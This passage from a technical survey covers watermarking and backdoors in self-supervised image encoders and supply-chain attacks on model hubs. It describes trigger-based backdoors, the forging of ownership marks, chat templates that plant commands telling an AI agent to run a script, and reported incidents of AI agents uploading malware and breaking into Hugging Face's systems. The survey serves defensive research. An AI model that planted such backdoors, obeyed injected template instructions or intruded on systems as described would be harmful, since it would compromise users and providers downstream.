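The pictures come from several unrelated datasets to help the effect carry over to tasks the owner has not seen. Any classifier head should then give most marked pictures the same label, and it does not matter which one. An owner can therefore use a result that would be useless to an attacker, such as the failed BadEncoder attack in which nearly all marked pictures got the same wrong label.

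The owner measures how varied the labels are by their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where p_c is the share of pictures that the service assigns to class c. Suppose the owner sends 100 marked pictures to a service with ten classes. If all of them get one label, the entropy is 0 bits. If each class gets ten pictures, it is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If 90 get one label and ten get another, it is 0.47 bits.

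No single cut-off works for every task, since an even spread over 43 traffic signs gives 5.43 bits. The owner therefore also sends several sets of unmarked pictures, with equal numbers from each class, and compares the results:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{median}-H_{\text{marked}}}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

This is Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, except that only unusually low values count. The owner claims the encoder if the index exceeds 3. If the median is 3.25 bits and the MAD is 0.02, a marked set with 0.47 bits has an index of about 94. A set with 3.10 bits, whose labels are still spread over nearly all the classes, has an index of 5. The test can therefore detect a mark that shifts only a small share of the labels. Across 22 marked models, three of which process text, the index ranged from 3.67 to 99.45.

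In *AWEncoder*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reverse the usual test by treating a low rate of changed labels as evidence of theft. The owner optimises a faint pattern against the clean encoder, so that any picture with the pattern added gets nearly the same embedding as a secret key image, here an aeroplane. The owner then trains the encoder to give pictures the same embedding with and without the pattern. The pattern changed 68% to 86% of labels in classifiers built on the clean encoder, but only 4% to 11% in those built on the marked encoder. Marking reduced accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points.

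### Marks that require embeddings

If the suspect sells embeddings, the owner can use a more detailed mark. SSLGuard's secret is a random vector of 256 numbers. The owner trains a trigger, the marked encoder and a small decoder network that converts each embedding into another vector of 256 numbers. The decoder's output should point in the same direction as the secret vector when the marked encoder processes pictures with the trigger, and be at right angles to it for other pictures and for the clean encoder.

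Two random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√256, or 0.06. SSLGuard counts a picture as a match if the similarity exceeds 0.5, and the owner claims ownership of the encoder if more than half of 100 secret pictures match.

*StegGuard* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and uses a fingerprint, which identifies an encoder by how it already behaves. One network is trained to hide 64 random bits in a picture, and another to read those bits from the encoder's embedding of it. With an unrelated encoder, the second network does no better than chance and gets about half the bits wrong. 1,000 pictures carry 64,000 bits, so if the errors are independent, chance would rarely move the error rate more than half a percentage point from 50%. The error rate can therefore identify a copy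 even when many bits are wrong.

Neither method is designed for services that return only labels. Lv and colleagues applied their entropy test to classifiers built on an SSLGuard encoder. The test's index was above 3 on STL10 but below 1 on the other three tasks, while their own mark scored between 47 and 89 on all four. SSLGuard's decoder can evidently detect a mark that has little effect on the labels.

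### Marks after fine-tuning and pruning

BadEncoder's backdoor usually disappears when a user fine-tunes the whole encoder. Most of these marks lasted better, probably in part because an owner needs only a measurable difference from unrelated encoders, averaged over hundreds of pictures, while an attacker needs marked pictures to get a chosen label.

The table covers the three marks that owners can check through labels. In the AWEncoder row, lower figures indicate theft.

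| Mark and measure | Unmarked encoder | Marked encoder | Marked, after full fine-tuning | Marked, after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues, labels changed | 5–55% | 80–94% | 82–87% | 60% with 80% of weights removed |
| The same mark, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 14–32% | 82–92% | 42–62% | 52–66% with 80% removed |
| SSL-WM, index on image tasks | at most 0.67 | 3.7–99 | 22–481 | above 3 with less than 30% removed |
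| AWEncoder, labels changed | 68–86% | 4–11% | 18–24% | 22–24% with 80% removed |

The two rows for Wu and colleagues' mark differ greatly after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and the two groups may have trained for different lengths of time. If Zhang and colleagues' figures are right, a single threshold for all tasks would be hard to set. In one unmarked classifier, 55% of labels changed, and a threshold above that would miss three of their six fine-tuned copies. An owner could instead set a threshold for each task by building classifiers on unmarked encoders.

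A high SSL-WM index does not necessarily mean a strong mark. On traffic signs, full fine-tuning raised the classifier's accuracy from 64.29% to 97.99% and its index from 53 to 481. The index probably rose because an accurate classifier gives almost the same entropy for every balanced set of unmarked pictures, which makes the MAD very small. Removing 90% of the weights brought the index below 3, but the pruned models' average accuracy was only 17.5%.

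The fine-tuning test for SSLGuard is much less informative. After pruning the encoder, Cong and colleagues trained it to match the marked encoder's embeddings again, which would probably restore the mark along with the accuracy. The test therefore does not show whether the mark survives fine-tuning for a new task. In the pruning test, the lowest share of matching pictures was exactly 50%, just short of what the rule requires. Cong and colleagues suggest that an owner could lower the threshold, since the clean encoders had no matches.

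### Marks after imitation

Imitation is a harder test for the mark, because the thief trains a new network on pictures without the trigger. In SSLGuard, the owner simulates this theft while planting the mark, by training a "shadow" encoder to imitate the marked one and adjusting the trigger and decoder until they work on both.

Cong and colleagues then stole each of three marked encoders in three ways. Between 90% and 100% of the secret pictures matched on the nine copies. When they planted the mark without the shadow encoder, no pictures matched on any of the three copies they tested, so the mark needs the shadow encoder to survive theft.

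These thefts were close to the rehearsal, since all used STL10 pictures and the same cosine similarity loss. One used a larger network, and another used STL10 pictures that were not in the rehearsal. None used Cont-Steal's contrastive loss. Sha and colleagues list watermarking among the defences that failed against Cont-Steal in most cases.

StegGuard's fingerprint also carried over to copies made by imitation. Ren and colleagues tested whether each suspect encoder differed from independent ones. The copies had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less, while independent encoders had p-values from 0.89 to 0.99. After further retraining of all layers, the weakest copy's p-value was about 0.01, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold but is much weaker evidence.

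The experiments on the three label-based marks do not test imitation, which Lv and colleagues leave for future work. An owner who rents out an encoder and later sees only a competitor's labels therefore has little evidence about which mark to choose.

### False claims against innocent encoders

An ownership test also must not flag encoders unrelated to the owner's. Wu and colleagues' trigger changed 54.94% of the labels predicted by an unmarked house-number classifier, and they list reducing false positives as a goal for future work.

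SSL-WM produced no false claims in tests on 22 unmarked models, whose highest index was 1.22. But two of these models had indices of −3.92 and −3.59. These negative values mean that the labels of marked pictures were unusually varied, so they do not count as evidence of theft. However, Lv and colleagues justify their threshold by noting that 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean. Two of the 22 values fell outside that range, which suggests that the index does not follow a normal distribution and that the risk of a false claim could be higher than they assume. The weakest marked model had an index of 3.67, which is closer to zero than the unmarked model at −3.92.

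AWEncoder seems to use the owner's encoder before marking as its unmarked comparison, and the pattern was designed to disturb that same network. An independently trained encoder might react less and be wrongly flagged as stolen, because a weak reaction counts as a sign of theft. It is reassuring that when Zhang and colleagues optimised a pattern on a different network, it still changed 60% to 67% of the labels from a classifier built on the marked encoder, so such patterns can carry over between encoders.

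SSLGuard's 0% match rate on clean encoders is weaker evidence than it looks, because training used those same encoders as examples to reject. Cong and colleagues also tried each owner's secret on the other two marked encoders, and no pictures matched in any of the six combinations. This is better evidence, because these encoders had played no part in creating the secret.

The clearest failure comes from a related problem, proving that someone pretrained an encoder on a particular dataset. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted the CTRL backdoor for this purpose. The dataset's owner adds CTRL's faint trigger to a small share of the pictures before publishing them, and later tests an encoder by checking whether marked pictures have embeddings significantly more similar to one another than unmarked pictures do.

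The test identified all six encoders pretrained on the marked dataset. But of 18 results for encoders pretrained on other data, nine also had p-values below 0.05. A stricter threshold would not separate the two groups, because an encoder pretrained on pictures of dogs had a lower p-value (10⁻⁴⁹) than one pretrained on the marked dataset (10⁻¹⁹).

A probable cause is that adding the same pattern to every picture makes the pictures more alike for any encoder. Feng and colleagues had seen a weak effect of this kind in a clean encoder. With enough pictures, even a small increase is statistically significant, so an owner should test whether the increase is larger than in encoders known not to be copies.

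Xie and colleagues instead propose a method that leaves the dataset unchanged. It measures how much an encoder's embeddings change when pictures are cropped and recoloured, since contrastive training makes embeddings change less for pictures the encoder has already seen. It then compares the suspect encoder with a reference encoder trained on other data. The method cleared all 18 innocent cases, but it did not work on encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Xie and colleagues built the CTRL test themselves as a comparison for their method, so a purpose-built backdoor test might do better.

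### Forged marks

Someone could also claim an encoder by finding a pattern that already affects it, because the ownership test can show that a pattern works but not who planted it. Lv and colleagues found such a pattern for an encoder carrying Wu and colleagues' mark. They optimised a patch to cause as many wrong labels as possible, and it changed 92.32% of labels, compared with 89.01% for the real trigger.

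The proposed defense against forgery is to generate the trigger with a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string and is practically impossible to reverse. The owner feeds it a name and a secret key and uses the output as the trigger. A forger who has found a working patch cannot produce a name and key that lead to it, and starting from a name and key gives the forger a pattern that the encoder was never trained to respond to.

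This does not stop an accuser from trying many keys. If the index did follow a normal distribution, a harmless pattern's index would exceed 3 by chance about 0.13% of the time. Someone who tried 1,000 keys on an innocent service, with new pictures each time, would have about a 74% chance of at least one success. With ten classes and 30 marked pictures per class, the 1,000 trials would take 300,000 marked queries. Owners could rule out this kind of search by publishing a dated record that commits them to one trigger before they release the encoder.

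A thief can also plant a second mark in a stolen encoder. When Cong and colleagues did this with SSLGuard, the original mark still matched on every secret picture, and the new one matched on at least 98%. Lv and colleagues argue that the owner would still win an ownership dispute, because the thief can only show an encoder with both marks, while the owner can show one with just the original.

A StegGuard match shows that two encoders are related but not which came first, because anyone who has the encoder can train networks to hide and read bits through it. Lv and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier fingerprinting method.

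### Marks as security risks

An honest owner's mark can look like an attack to a customer. SSL-WM trains an encoder to give unrelated pictures nearly the same embedding when they contain a small pattern. DECREE searches for this behavior, so it would probably flag the encoder if a customer scanned it.

Lv and colleagues tested other detectors on four classifiers built on marked encoders. Neural Cleanse reported suspicious classes in three of them, and ABS in two. Lv and colleagues consider this favourable to their mark, because the patterns the detectors reconstructed had little or nothing in common with the real trigger. Repairs based on Neural Cleanse's patterns left the index between 4.5 and 38, so a thief could not have removed the mark this way. But a customer would still have seen an alarm. The paper does not report scans of unmarked classifiers, so the mark may not have caused the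 alarms.

To explain an alarm, the owner could reveal the trigger along with the name and key that produced it. This would show that the pattern was an ownership mark, but thieves would also learn what to remove. Without that disclosure, the customer has to trust the owner's claim that the backdoor is harmless.

Repairs designed for customers can also help thieves. MIMIC trains a new encoder to imitate a suspect one on clean pictures, which is very similar to theft by imitation. SSLGuard's mark disappeared under imitation when the owner had not used a shadow encoder to rehearse it, so a repair like MIMIC could remove some marks. A malicious supplier might use the same rehearsal to make a backdoor survive MIMIC, but Cong and colleagues tested only ownership marks.

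If the secret leaks, anyone can use some marks to attack the owner's honest customers. Wu and colleagues' trigger would make the customers' classifiers mislabel most pictures. SSL-WM's trigger would push pictures towards one label, which an attacker could discover with a few queries. Generating the trigger with a hash function prevents false claims but does not make a leaked trigger less effective.

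The ownership test can leak the secret pattern, because the owner has to send marked pictures to the suspected thief. Lv and colleagues recommend sending them occasionally among many more unmarked ones, and suggest using several accounts. A leak would matter less with AWEncoder, since the marked encoder hardly reacts to the secret pattern, and StegGuard plants no trigger in the encoder.

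## Observations of model hubs and encoder services

Anyone who wants a ready-made encoder can download its weights from a model hub or pay a company to run it. Hub users can scan and retrain what they download, but a copied name may mislead them about who supplied it. Customers of an encoder service receive only embeddings, and the company can replace the encoder without telling them.

### Downloads of public encoders

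Hugging Face is a public hub where anyone can publish model files. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 is one of its most popular image encoders, though its reported download counts vary widely. One copy of OpenAI's *Model Card* showed 6,420,782 downloads in the previous month, while two lists on Hugging Face showed 28.8 million and 33 million. The DINOv3 figures below come from a Hugging Face list of Meta's models, and the DINOv2 figure comes from that encoder's own Hugging Face page. The counts date from different times, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

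| Encoder | Publisher | Downloads in a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 6.4 to 33 million |
| FashionCLIP | An individual's account | 2.44 million |
| BiomedCLIP | Microsoft | 831,000 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION | 398,000 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt Small | Meta | 202,000 |
| DINOv2 Base with registers | Meta | 142,226 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | Meta | 107,000 |

An automated system may download the same file many times, so these numbers don't count people, but they do show how unevenly users are spread across the hub's models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models, or 0.01% of all models, account for 49.6% of downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads. An attacker who uploads an altered encoder under an unknown name will therefore probably reach almost nobody. The attacker would reach far more people by altering a popular encoder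 or passing off an altered copy as the original.

OpenAI's model card for CLIP lists any deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope and calls for task-specific testing. Such tests would measure accuracy on ordinary images, and a well-made backdoor hardly changes that accuracy.

### What an encoder service returns

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) describes the standard form of encoder as a service, which has a single interface that returns embeddings. The customer sends it every training image and, later, every new image that needs a label.

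REaaS adds a second interface for customers who want a guarantee that small changes to a picture cannot alter its label. The customer first works out how far the embedding could move without changing the head's answer. For a linear head, this distance R_F is the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the same quantity that determines how close a BadEncoder image must come to its reference. The customer sends R_F and the picture to the provider, which returns a distance R in terms of pixels:

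$$R=\max\{\,r : U(x,r)<R_F\,\}$$

U(x, r) is an upper bound on how far the embedding of picture x can move if the picture changes by at most r. The provider finds R by repeatedly narrowing a range. Suppose R_F is 0.5. If r = 0.4 gives a bound of 0.8, which exceeds R_F, the provider tries 0.2. If that gives a bound of 0.35, R lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the provider tries 0.3 next.

Without this interface, a customer could get a similar guarantee only by sending many noisy copies of each image. In Qu and colleagues' example, this takes 25 queries per training image and 10,000 per test image, whereas REaaS takes one per training image and two per test image.

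They also pretrain the encoder with a penalty that limits how much it can amplify changes to a picture. With a head for house numbers, this raised the average guaranteed distance from 0.011 for a standard encoder to 0.275. Even 0.275 is too small to cover the triggers described earlier. With pixel values from 0 to 1, BadEncoder's white square changes a 32 × 32 colour picture by a distance of about 11, and INACTIVE's nearly invisible trigger changes it by about 0.5.

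REaaS protects against outsiders who tamper with images, but it doesn't protect customers from a dishonest provider. The provider calculates R, so it could return any number it liked. It could also leave the penalty out of pretraining.

### Noise and scrambling against copying

Providers also have reason to distrust customers, who may use the embeddings to copy the encoder. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, propose a defence that makes the embeddings less useful to a thief during the copying. They observe that a customer with one task, such as reading house numbers, gets embeddings from a small region of the embedding space, while a thief copying the whole encoder needs embeddings from all over it.

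B4B divides the space into "buckets" so that similar embeddings usually fall into the same one, and tracks the share E of buckets that each customer has reached. It then adds random noise to the customer's embeddings with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\lambda\left(e^{(E/\beta)\ln(\alpha/\lambda)}-1\right)$$

The provider chooses α, roughly the noise added once a customer has reached a share β of the buckets, and λ, which keeps the noise low before that. With α = 5, β = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, the noise is about 0.01 for a customer who has reached 10% of the buckets, 0.21 at 45% and 4.99 at 90%.

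A thief could try to stay below the limit by opening several accounts, so B4B also transforms each customer's embeddings differently, for instance by shuffling their entries or inserting constants. A head trained on one account's embeddings still works, but a thief has to undo the transformations before combining embeddings from several accounts. Dubiński and colleagues report that legitimate customers lose almost no accuracy.

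These measures could hinder a customer who is looking for a backdoor. Training DeDe's decoder on varied images would fill many buckets and trigger added noise, which could mask the very small differences between embeddings that BackdoorIDS relies on. Inserting the same constants into every embedding also makes the embeddings more alike. No experiment described here combines B4B with either detector, so the size of the effect is unknown.

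### What each route allows

| Attack or defence | Encoder from a hub | Encoder as a service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor in the weights | Possible | Possible |
| Backdoor that the user's fine-tuning activates | Possible | Only if the service offers fine-tuning |
| Malicious code on the user's computer | Possible, through loaders and unsafe files | Not through embeddings alone |
| Replacing the encoder after adoption | Only if the user downloads it again | Possible at any time |
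| Giving one customer a different encoder | Difficult, because the files are public | Possible |
| Checking file hashes and signatures | Available | Not available |
| Scanning the weights with DECREE or CLIP-Inspector | Available | Not available |
| Repair by fine-tuning, pruning, MIMIC or Mudjacking | Available | Only the provider can do it |
| Checking incoming pictures with DeDe or BackdoorIDS | Available | Available, but each query costs money |

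Everyone who downloads a particular version of a public encoder gets the same weights, so a researcher who finds a backdoor can warn all the others. A malicious service, however, could run a clean encoder for most customers and a backdoored one for a single target, and other people's tests would not detect the backdoor.

The two routes often overlap. On Replicate, which runs models for others, a third-party account offers OpenAI's CLIP through an interface. The entry, *cjwbw/clip-vit-large-patch14*, lists 15.5 million runs and a latest version that is three and a half years old. Microsoft's model catalogue lists one of Meta's encoders as *Facebook DinoV2 Image Embeddings ViT Base*. Customers of either have to trust the host as well as the original trainer. The Replicate entry shows a version number, which helps customers notice announced updates, but they still rely on the host to run the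 version it lists.

### Malicious uploads to Hugging Face

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the largest search for malicious models, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, or about one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five held language models in GGUF, a file format popular for running chatbots on home computers.

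In the main campaign, the attacker appended a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely to the end of two model files. Software that loads such files ignores anything after the weights. The attacker later changed the chat template, a small program that assembles the text the model receives, so that the model would begin every answer with a command that started the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. In the other campaign, a trigger phrase in the user's message caused the template to insert false instructions telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This hidden, triggered behaviour resembles a backdoor, but it does not involve the weights.

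Düzgün's tool for cleaning these files removes the hidden program and the harmful template but leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in the weights, like BadEncoder's, would remain. The count of five gives almost no information about how many encoders on the hub have altered weights.

Two days before the scan, the security company JFrog reported that an AI agent had been publishing malicious models on the hub. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's report, the agent uploaded a supposed version of the language model Llama with a program for stealing passwords and keys in its files. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets. Five hours after that, the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning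 about it. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

An attacker can also fake popularity. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an upload in May 2026 that imitated an OpenAI model and copied its description almost word for word. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers. In under 18 hours, the repository topped the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, partly because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. A high download count is therefore not reliable evidence that a copy of an encoder is genuine.

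Some abuse of Hugging Face involves no model. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Spaces, small web applications hosted on the site, to advertise fake cheats for computer games.

The most serious incident for honest suppliers was a break-in at the hub itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported in July that an autonomous AI agent system had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stolen credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but it was still assessing other damage when it published the disclosure. An intruder with the right access could have replaced a well-known encoder under its real name without any mistake by the supplier or the users.

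None of these incidents involved an encoder with a backdoor in its weights. Attackers may prefer stolen passwords, which they can use or sell immediately, whereas a backdoored encoder is useless until a trigger reaches a system built on it. But such an encoder would also be much harder to notice, because it runs no suspicious program, contacts no unknown server, and its accuracy looks normal. The lack of a case among these incidents is therefore weak evidence that no one has tried.

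A direct survey of popular encoders seems feasible. DECREE scans a small encoder in seconds, and even a much slower scan would be practical for the 200 models that account for about half of all downloads. Such a survey would probably miss faint triggers that cover the whole image.

### Reused and copied names

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, such as DentalAI/toothfAIry, a fictional example from Saraf and Balassiano's *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). They found that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the same account name and upload a different model under it.

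If the organisation also deleted the model, users may get a warning, because their programs stop working until someone takes over the name. Users get no such warning if the organisation first transferred the model to a new owner, for instance after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and their programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests return the attacker's files.

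Saraf and Balassiano tested Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose original publishers no longer had Hugging Face accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computers. When the services ran the models, this code gave the researchers access to the machines. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names anyone could register.

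Google has since started daily scans for models with missing publishers. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained.

They used malicious code because it proves access immediately, but the same method would deliver an altered encoder. If the replacement had the same architecture and had been trained with BadEncoder's L2 loss to preserve the original's embeddings of ordinary images, existing heads would continue to work and users would have little reason to investigate.

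An attacker can also register a name that resembles a trusted one, a practice that Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* calls namesquatting. A familiar word in a model's name is poor evidence of its origin. For example, *openai-clip-vit-large-patch14* on Hugging Face comes from an account unconnected with OpenAI, and has no description and 33 downloads in a month. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with it, but a user cannot tell from the name whether anyone did.

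Other copies come with a way to check them. Hugging Face's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* is labeled as an unchanged copy of the CLIP version that LLaVA uses, and the accompanying download program verifies the file's SHA-256 checksum. This check is only as reliable as the source of the expected checksum, so a cautious user would get that from OpenAI rather than from whoever made the copy.

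Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers specify an exact version, using the identifier that Hugging Face gives to each saved state of a repository, so that the program will not silently load the newest files if someone else takes over the name. For important systems, they advise keeping a private copy. Both measures preserve whatever the developer first downloaded, including any backdoor in it.

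### File formats and scanners

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file. The first fake model in the JFrog case contained two malicious pickle files. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, block these by default and load only the weights.

Safetensors, a newer format, stores arrays of numbers and no commands. Its loader also rejects any file with bytes left over after the last array, so an attacker could not append a program as in the GGUF campaign. But other files in the repository can still be dangerous. The fake Llama model also had a configuration file that pointed to the attacker's Python code, which would run if the user allowed the model to load its own code. In HiddenLayer's example, the instructions told users to run the script, so the attack did not need a flaw in any format.

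None of these measures protects against a backdoor in the weights. An encoder altered by BadEncoder still consists of ordinary numerical arrays, which a safetensors file can store just as it stores the original weights.

Security scanners have much the same limit. Protect AI's *openai / clip-vit-base-patch32* rates an OpenAI encoder "Safe" after a scan in October 2024, and lists the configuration, vocabulary and weight files in the repository. The published verdict includes no test of how the encoder responds to images with and without a trigger, so "Safe" is not a statement about the encoder's behaviour.

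File scanners can miss malicious code. The second model in the JFrog case had no pickle files for a scanner to flag. Düzgün warns that antivirus programs do not recognise the compressed program in the GGUF campaign, and that checks covering only the last few kilobytes of a file miss it too.

### What a signature proves

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file, including weights and configuration, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if any file has changed since signing.

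Users also have to check who signed an encoder. Anyone can create a key and sign an altered encoder, and its files will pass verification against that signature. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells users of IBM's Granite models to require a particular IBM address as the signer. HiddenLayer, which helped write the signing standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

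| Source of the altered encoder | Does checking the expected signer reveal it? |
| --- | --- |
| A third party republishes an altered copy | Yes |
| An attacker takes over an abandoned name | Yes |
| An intruder replaces files on the hub | Yes, unless the intruder also has the signing key |
| The original trainer plants the backdoor | No |
| An honest publisher signs an encoder that was already altered | No |

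The last case matters because suppliers often build on one another's work. If someone adapts a backdoored encoder to medical images and signs the result, the signature identifies that person but does not prove that the starting weights were clean. Maruseac and colleagues say the group behind the standard is working on adding information such as the model version and the sources of training data. Once someone has found a backdoor, a record of the starting weights would help users trace which systems contain the bad encoder.

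Signatures would be most useful against attackers who alter someone else's encoder. If users accepted only files signed by the original trainer, an attacker would have to steal the trainer's key or persuade users to accept a different publisher. Adapted encoders such as FashionCLIP weaken this protection because their weights are meant to differ from the original, and users have to accept a new publisher to get them.

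### Checking a service for changes

Customers of an encoder service cannot hash the model's files, but they can check whether its outputs change. A customer could save the embeddings of a hundred ordinary pictures on the first day and request them again every week. If the provider switched to a backdoored encoder, the embeddings would probably change slightly. With BadVision, for example, the average similarity to the original features was 0.95 for CLIP and 0.87 for EVA. An unchanged encoder should score 1, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

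Repeatedly sending the same pictures to an encoder service and comparing their embeddings would reveal that the encoder had been replaced, but not whether the replacement was malicious, since an honest upgrade would also change the embeddings. The noise that B4B adds to embeddings would make small changes harder to detect. A dishonest provider might also recognise the repeated pictures and return their old embeddings, so the customer should occasionally include new pictures and save the embeddings from several dates for comparison.

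If the backdoor was there on the first day, the record will show no change. For a service that claims to run a public encoder, such as the CLIP model on Replicate, a better check is to download the official weights, run them on a sample of new pictures, and compare the results with the service's embeddings. The customer doesn't need to know the trigger, and doesn't need a powerful computer for a few hundred pictures. This check isn't possible for a private encoder whose weights nobody outside the company has seen.
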